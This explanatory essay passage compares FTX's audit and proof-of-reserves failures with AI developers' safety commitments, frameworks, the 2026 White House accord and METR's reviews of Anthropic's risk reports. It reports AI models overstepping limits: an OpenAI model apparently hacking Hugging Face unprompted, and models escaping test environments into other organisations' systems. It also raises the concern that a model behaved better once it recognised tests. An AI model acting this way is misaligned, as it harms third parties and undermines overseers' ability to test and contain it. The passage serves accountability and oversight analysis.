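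Ray reproduces an FTX Trading balance sheet for 30 September 2022 with about $2.26 billion of assets and $466 million of liabilities, an apparent surplus of $1.8 billion. It listed nothing for the crypto that customers had deposited, and six weeks later the exchange could not pay those customers.

A full count would have measured the shortfall only on the date the auditor chose. A count at the end of 2021 would have caught any customer money already missing, but some of the largest withdrawals came in 2022, when Alameda's lenders recalled their loans. Prager Metis contacted FTX in late August that year to plan the next audit, which would have covered the year to 31 December. FTX went bankrupt in November, so even an excellent annual audit could have missed much of the shortfall.

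### How proof of reserves works

An exchange could show much more often that it has its customers' coins. After FTX failed, several exchanges began publishing a "proof of reserves", a procedure for showing that an exchange controls certain crypto assets. Customers also need to know how much the exchange owes, because a wallet with 20 coins is not enough if the exchange owes 60.

Proving how much an exchange owes its customers is harder. The simplest way is to publish every customer's name and balance. Each customer can then find their own entry, and anyone can check that no balance is below zero and that the entries add up to the stated total. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, began with this method in an essay that ChainCatcher republished. It would work, but it would make balances public that most customers would rather keep private.

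A Merkle tree reveals less. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. It is practically impossible to find two different pieces of data with the same code, or to recover the data from its code unless the data can be guessed.

Take an exchange that owes Ann 10 coins, Ben 20 and Chloe 30, and has a fourth account with nothing in it. The exchange hashes each customer's name and balance with a secret random number, so that outsiders can't guess the names. It then joins the accounts in pairs. Each new entry, or node, has a sum and a hash. For Ann and Ben the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and the hash is

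H(Ann's hash, 10, Ben's hash, 20).

The exchange does the same for Chloe and the fourth account, then joins the two pairs into a final node, called the root, which it publishes. The table gives the sums for this honest tree and for one in which the fourth account belongs to an insider and has a balance of minus 40.

| Node | Honest tree | Insider at −40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ann | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 |
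| Chloe | 30 | 30 |
| Fourth account | 0 | −40 |
| Ann + Ben | 30 | 30 |
| Chloe + fourth account | 30 | −10 |
| Root (total owed) | 60 | 20 |

To check the honest tree, Ann needs her own details and two nodes from the exchange, Ben's and the one for the other pair. She combines her entry with Ben's, combines the result with the other pair's node, and sees whether she gets the published root. If the exchange had left her out or recorded 5 coins instead of 10, the hashes would not match. Even with about a million customers, each needs only 20 nodes from the exchange, because each level of the tree has half as many nodes as the one below.

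In the second tree, Ann's, Ben's and Chloe's balances are correct and the customers are still entitled to 60 coins, but the root shows a total of 20. An exchange with 20 coins in its wallet would appear able to pay everyone.

Any of them could catch the trick if the exchange sends the sums along with the hashes. Ann and Ben would both receive a node marked −10, and Chloe would receive one marked −40. A proper checking program rejects any negative number. The trick therefore works only if the exchange hides the sums or customers check only that their own entry is there.

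### Alameda as the account at minus 40

The insider's balance can be genuine. Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe deposit 60 coins, and a favoured trading firm with nothing in its account withdraws 40 of them. The exchange now has 20 coins, and its software correctly records the trading firm's balance as −40. If the exchange adds up all the accounts, it gets total liabilities of 20, the same as the number of coins it has left.

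FTX's software let Alameda do this on a scale of billions of dollars. The mistake would be to subtract Alameda's debt from what FTX owed everyone else, because FTX still owes Ann her 10 coins whatever Alameda owes. Money that a borrower owes the exchange should be listed as an asset, where a reader can ask whether the borrower is able to repay it.

People in the industry knew about the problem. When Binance published a proof of reserves weeks after FTX's collapse, Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the exchange Kraken, called its statement of assets "pointless without liabilities" and argued that a Merkle tree needs an auditor to check it. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied with a self-attestation that there were "absolutely no negative balances involved", according to Forkast's *Changpeng Zhao says Binance has ‘no negative balances involved’*.

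Newer systems can replace that assurance with a mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. OtterSec's *PoRv2* describes software that proves that the balances add up and that none is negative, while keeping them private. OtterSec makes the software, so its account is not independent, but it has published the code for others to inspect.

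An exchange can also cheat by leaving customers out of its reported liabilities, and only those customers can notice. If 1% of customers check and the exchange drops 500 accounts at random, the chance that none of the 500 checks is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But a dishonest exchange would drop people who had not logged in for years, because they are unlikely to check.

### What such reports leave out

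The American audit regulator's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (PCAOB, March 2023) warns investors that proof of reserve reports are not audits and give the public no "meaningful assurance". The document represents the views of staff in the regulator's investor advocate's office, not necessarily those of its board.

The staff pointed out that a report may cover only assets and that it describes a single moment, so the exchange could borrow coins the day before and return them the day after. In some engagements, the exchange's managers choose which procedures the accountant performs and can decide whether to publish the result.

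FTX could easily have inflated the reserves shown in a proof by borrowing coins from Alameda for a day. A proof limited to crypto would also have missed the dollars that customers had wired to Alameda's bank accounts. To expose FTX, a report would have had to include dollars, match each type of coin to what customers had deposited, and exclude negative balances. An unannounced check of this kind would have worked on any day when money was missing, but FTX could have declined to take part.

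By 2025, several large exchanges, including Binance, Kraken and OKX, were regularly publishing proofs of reserves. In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to exchanges since December 2024, with a transition until July 2026 for some existing firms. It requires exchanges to keep customers' crypto separate from their own and to prevent its use for their own account, but it does not require a Merkle tree or a public proof of reserves. FTX had promised much the same protections, so the rule depends on someone checking that exchanges comply.

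In July 2025, the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which sets stricter reporting rules for issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. Issuers must publish the make-up of their reserves every month and have a registered accounting firm examine the report. The largest must also have annual audits. The Act takes effect by January 2027, and these duties do not apply to an exchange that only holds customers' coins.

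Customers can still mistake a more limited check for an audit. The SEC has warned about labels such as "Valuation Audit" for services that fall short of an audit under the PCAOB's standards.

### Could a determined fraudster have beaten any auditor?

A fraudster who controls a company's records can forge contracts, invent customers and coach employees, and auditors look at only a sample of what they receive. FTX's executives did falsify documents, but that doesn't by itself show that no audit could have stopped them.

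The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, partly supports this view. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to have in the Philippines turned out not to exist. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had audited it for about a decade, and for several years relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

When EY finally pressed the two banks that supposedly held the money, they replied that the papers were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within about ten days. Junior bank employees had apparently helped produce some of the forgeries, so even a document from a bank can mislead. But the banks' direct replies exposed a fraud that years of audits had missed.

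By the SEC's account, Prager Metis already had the genuine wiring instructions and the record of the transfers, so catching FTX should have been easier than seeing through a perfect forgery. An opinion piece published by CoinDesk (2024) argues that the fault lay with this audit, which fell below the minimum standard of care, rather than with auditing in general. Armanino's work for Binance gives some support to that view, since the firm had reported that Binance mixed company and client funds in 2021, according to Blockworks' *Auditor Armanino Said Binance Mixed Company, Client Funds in 2021*.

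FTX ended up with an auditor that did not understand it because more cautious firms were unwilling to take the job, and FTX kept looking until one agreed. That firm gave the clean opinion that FTX's investors saw. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, used a tiny suburban practice whose only active accountant later pleaded guilty to fraud. A company with something to hide can choose a weak auditor, and the firms that refuse the work have no general duty to warn the public.

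## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their word?

FTX's central claim was that it held its customers' money, which was either true or false on any given day. AI developers' safety commitments are mostly promises about the future, such as to test the next model before release, guard it against theft, or hold it back if it proves too dangerous. A company can break such a promise without having lied, because it may interpret the wording in its own favor when the time comes or rewrite it shortly beforehand.

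AI developers have made safety promises to two American administrations, at an international summit and in their own policies. As far as outsiders can tell, they have kept many of the easier ones and loosened several of the more demanding ones.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to attack their own models to look for dangers and to have outside experts do the same, a practice called red-teaming. They promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws,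 label AI-made images and sound, publish reports on each major model, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, these provisions did not apply to a company that only caught up with its rivals.

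Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report or offers a bug bounty, but they can't see which employees have access to the model weights or what the company told a government in private. The commitments named no monitor and set no penalty, so a company that broke one risked little beyond embarrassment. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues.

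*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It answers each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

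The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what it had promised.

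The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure can be right. None of the other five companies scored more than two of the three available points, so the average can't be higher than 20.8% (5 × 66.7% ÷ 16).

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a commitment had been kept, so a score of 69% does not mean that 69% of promises were kept. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero for security.

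Some of the points are also too generous. The commitment on labelling AI-made images and sound scored highest, at 92.2%, partly because companies that don't make image or sound models got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise was "protecting children", with no further detail, so it's hard to say what would count as breaking it.

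### Seoul and the safety frameworks

AI developers made much more specific promises in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to include the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

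An outsider could therefore check whether a document existed by a certain date and whether it contained a threshold. It was harder to see what happened when a model approached the threshold, because each company set its own threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. The signatories promised only to be "appropriately transparent" about their approach, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Both the Seoul and White House commitments relied on companies to keep their word, although California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

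*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. Six other signatories, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had not published one.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and nuclear engineers have had decades longer to practise. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores.

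The frameworks were weakest on the points where an outsider would most want specifics. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third of the twelve. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

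### Why one company can score 83% and 33%

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' wider conduct as well as their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

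A company's score in the index depends partly on whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not. The index also records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being, which is more a political position than a safety practice. Reviewers could weigh the evidence in each area as they liked.

| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
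|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of doing something towards a loosely worded promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether the wording of its framework would satisfy a nuclear safety engineer. The same two companies top all three columns, which is mildly reassuring about the rankings.

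All three studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also used press reports and outside benchmark results, but says it "must assume official reports are truthful", which is a large assumption for a safety grade. FTX would probably have done well on a similar scorecard in 2021, since it had audited accounts, a published insurance fund and automatic liquidation.

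### Late papers and generous readings

Outsiders can sometimes catch a missed promise without inside access when the promise was to publish a document. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results. xAI published the final framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted.

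xAI's final framework did contain an unusually clear rule. If a model lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's explanation was that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher's article presents the findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken promises and so tends to find them, but it includes the companies' replies.

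OpenAI had a similar dispute over its own wording in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators read the passage and found it unambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model is released.

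The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy is to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson added that Google had done further safety tests and that the model had passed. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which is plausible, though only Google knows. If so, the public had used Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days before seeing its safety report.

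None of these cases shows that anyone was harmed. But in the OpenAI and xAI cases, the company decided what its own rule meant after it had a product ready to sell.

Companies have also changed the rules themselves. When xAI replaced its draft framework with the final version, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for a model that could substantially speed up AI research. The earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three oversight councils with a general phrase about appropriate governance.

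Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might tighten its practice while simplifying its paperwork, or might have learned that an old threshold made no sense. But neither company published a log of its changes with reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic did publish its reasons, at length. In September 2023 it had issued the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any developer. The policy made "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would put matching safeguards in place, and it would pause if it couldn't.

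Anthropic kept at least one expensive part of this promise. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) says it has taken such precautions even when unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but anyone with access to the model can at least test the filters.

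On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. The company gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Models now passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower and better studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

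In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, add the argument about competition. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the most careful developer would fall behind and the world might be no safer. They think this problem is real. They also report that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the second version of the policy widened that exception to cover any rival about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection.

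Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, though he grants that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

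According to Gallagher, Karnofsky also admitted that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But the people deciding whether a model had crossed the line knew that saying it had might halt the business, and outsiders had to trust them if they said it hadn't. Under any framework of this type, a stricter promise can make a company's own measurements less believable.

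Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It replaced the pause commitment with a list of public but non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, in which it makes its case about the overall level of danger, including from some models that only its staff can use. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to mildly favour it, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. That seems right, but the new arrangement is still mostly self-attestation, since Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Anthropic also issued four more versions of the policy between April and July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

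Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewriting as an excuse. By July the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic can't have caused all of this, because Google DeepMind had already allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models.

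Comparisons of this sort can allow risk to keep rising, even though they sound reasonable. Suppose each developer may release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten such releases, the risk would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though every company had followed its policy.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 an OpenAI model, apparently without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball writes that the hack set off that year's push for new safety measures.

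Questions soon followed about how carefully OpenAI had tested. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored concerns staff raised months earlier about the security of its models. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that is accurate, people inside the company knew about a weakness that outsiders could not see. Still, better checks might not have prevented the hack, and a few emails may show only one side of a long argument.

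*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed testing incidents in which its models reached beyond their test environments. Meta has disclosed such incidents too, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing this. The 2023 commitments included testing whether models could hack, but nothing about keeping the models contained during those tests.

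A class action over the Hugging Face incident is now before a California court. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated the state's computer fraud law, and they argue that OpenAI can't use the model's autonomy as a defense. The court could order OpenAI to hand over its testing records, which no voluntary commitment has required.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. The document is two pages long and asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

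1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

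On paper, this design is better than the promises of 2023 because it separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them. FTX had no such separation, though any large bank has something like it.

The signatories set no dates at first, but agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies agreed only to "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

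In the new year, outsiders will be able to ask each company whether it has a team, an auditor and a roadmap, but they may not learn much more. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and doesn't define who counts as independent. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires publishing them. The White House describes the auditor's job as to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a full examination with a stated conclusion to an occasional phone call. FTX had two outside auditors, so it could have kept a promise to hire one.

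A company that misses a date faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) also summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do".

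### The case for promising anyway

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives several reasons not to dismiss such commitments as public relations, despite this record.

One advantage of voluntary commitments is that a company can adopt a policy in weeks, while a legislature may take years. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and for a time these were the only written rules on what to do about a dangerous model. Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so without voluntary commitments, much of the field in America would have had none.

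Voluntary commitments also let companies learn what works. Nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good threshold for biological risk, and a law passed that year might have locked in a bad one. Anthropic found by trying its thresholds that they were too vague to settle the question they were meant to settle. Wildeford compares this with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to draw on AI companies' frameworks in a similar way.

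Promises can also acquire legal force indirectly. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for hacking ability before release, one that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This works best when the practice is specific. A general commitment to "advancing privacy" would be of little help to a plaintiff.

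Wildeford doesn't think any of this is enough. He describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the developers might prefer a world where everyone is careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than the others, and each knows it. The aviation industry also had decades to learn from its crashes, whereas a bad enough accident with AI might leave no chance to improve the rules.

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit this account fairly well. Developers have mostly published the documents they promised, and some have built costly safeguards. But four leading companies weakened the pledge to stop, which would have cost the most, within about two years of Seoul. Anthropic's reasons for doing so may be good, but they are also reasons not to expect a company to make that promise alone.

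Gallagher also points out that AI developers write their own rules, whereas a separate board supervised by the markets regulator writes the accounting standards that auditors apply to companies listed on American stock exchanges. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed framework to comply with it and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked the company against the less detailed framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic had designed that framework to be easy to pass.

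## What have outside assessors been able to verify at AI companies?

Outside assessors have found errors in an AI developer's safety reports that ordinary readers could not have found. The developer gave them the access they needed to do this, and until recently it could also stop them from publishing. The fullest public record of this work comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which has let METR review its risk reports since 2025. That doesn't mean Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

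### What a full audit would examine

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of companies that build frontier models. An auditor would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Comparison with industry best practice would help with the problem Gallagher describes, because a company can't lower the standard for everyone as easily as it can write itself an easy framework. It would not solve the problem completely, since a whole industry's standards can fall, as the retreat from pledges to pause shows.

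The audit would cover the whole organisation. Suppose a laboratory tests a chatbot and finds that it refuses to help with hacking. That result doesn't show whether a thief could copy the weights and remove the refusals, or what employees do with a less restricted version inside the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one isolated part. An investor made the same error if they took a clean audit opinion on FTX's exchange as reassurance about the whole group, which included Alameda.

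Auditors would need to see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of who decided what. They would also interview staff. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share, although someone would then have to check that system.

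A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, whereas a correct opinion on a company's 2021 accounts stays correct. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For example, an auditor who found that a model's filters blocked questions about weapons might make the finding conditional on the company leaving the filters unchanged. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

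Such a rule could have helped FTX's investors. Prager Metis issued its last clean opinion in April 2022, and by June Alameda was repaying its lenders with customers' money. An opinion that depended on Alameda's debt to the exchange staying near $1.2 billion would have lapsed within months, provided someone was monitoring the debt.

Three of the proposal's many authors work at METR, and others work at organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have something to gain from the idea. Their statements about what auditors can't yet do are more believable because admitting those limits goes against that interest.

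### The four AI Assurance Levels

Honest audits can differ greatly in how much they leave unexamined. Brundage and colleagues propose grading each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies, mainly about one system | Yes, the best of existing practice |
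| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, with more private evidence and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor still can't rule out a serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would leave room for a serious deception | No |

The first row describes the field in early 2026, when even the best outside assessors still relied heavily on what companies told them. To reach AAL-4, an auditor might have to establish that the model being tested is the one the company actually uses, and that the company isn't running a second project in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to find ways of doing this at a reasonable cost.

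This scale is for AI developers, so FTX's audits are hard to place on it, but they would probably have been near the bottom. The auditors saw contracts and account records that outsiders never saw, access similar to what AAL-2 describes, but they examined only the two exchanges and not the whole group. Both audit firms also accepted Bankman-Fried's own confirmation of debts between his companies.

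An AAL-2 audit would probably have been enough to expose FTX's deception. An AAL-4 audit, which is meant for a company that hides its deception well, was probably unnecessary because FTX hid its deception badly. An auditor at AAL-2 looks at the whole company and relies less on its statements, and Prager Metis already had the instructions that sent customers' dollars to Alameda's bank accounts.

A label such as "AAL-2" would not have protected anyone by itself. Prager Metis wrote that it had followed American auditing standards, and it could have claimed AAL-2 just as easily. Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit auditors and a body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could hold them to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation.

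### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic builds its risk reports as chains of claims, so an outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports each one. In its misalignment section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice.

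The earliest of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what Anthropic had decided to remove. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review, which places the review far below AAL-4.

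In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared five passages cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. It also worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

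### A survey of sixteen people

The next review focused on a staff survey. Anthropic had concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The worry is that an AI system able to do AI research could improve AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Anthropic's automated tests no longer helped much because the model did too well on most of them, so the company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

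Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold". Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or thought less of the model on reflection. A careful reader could learn this from the system card. But Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though, as it told METR privately, that person had never directly answered the question.

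One answer out of 16 makes little difference by itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found a much bigger problem in the survey form, which the public had not seen. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If the other 15 respondents had all thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, the survey result would have been the same.

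The form's wording also encouraged reassuring answers. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with employees who gave worrying answers. METR had no reason to think that anyone pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

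METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model could not fully replace a researcher. METR argued that research could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's most important finding was that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

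Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. METR published two versions, one assessing the report as received and one allowing for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The work took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

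### "Far from adequate"

Anthropic's August risk report made the broader claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made some small changes after the company commented.

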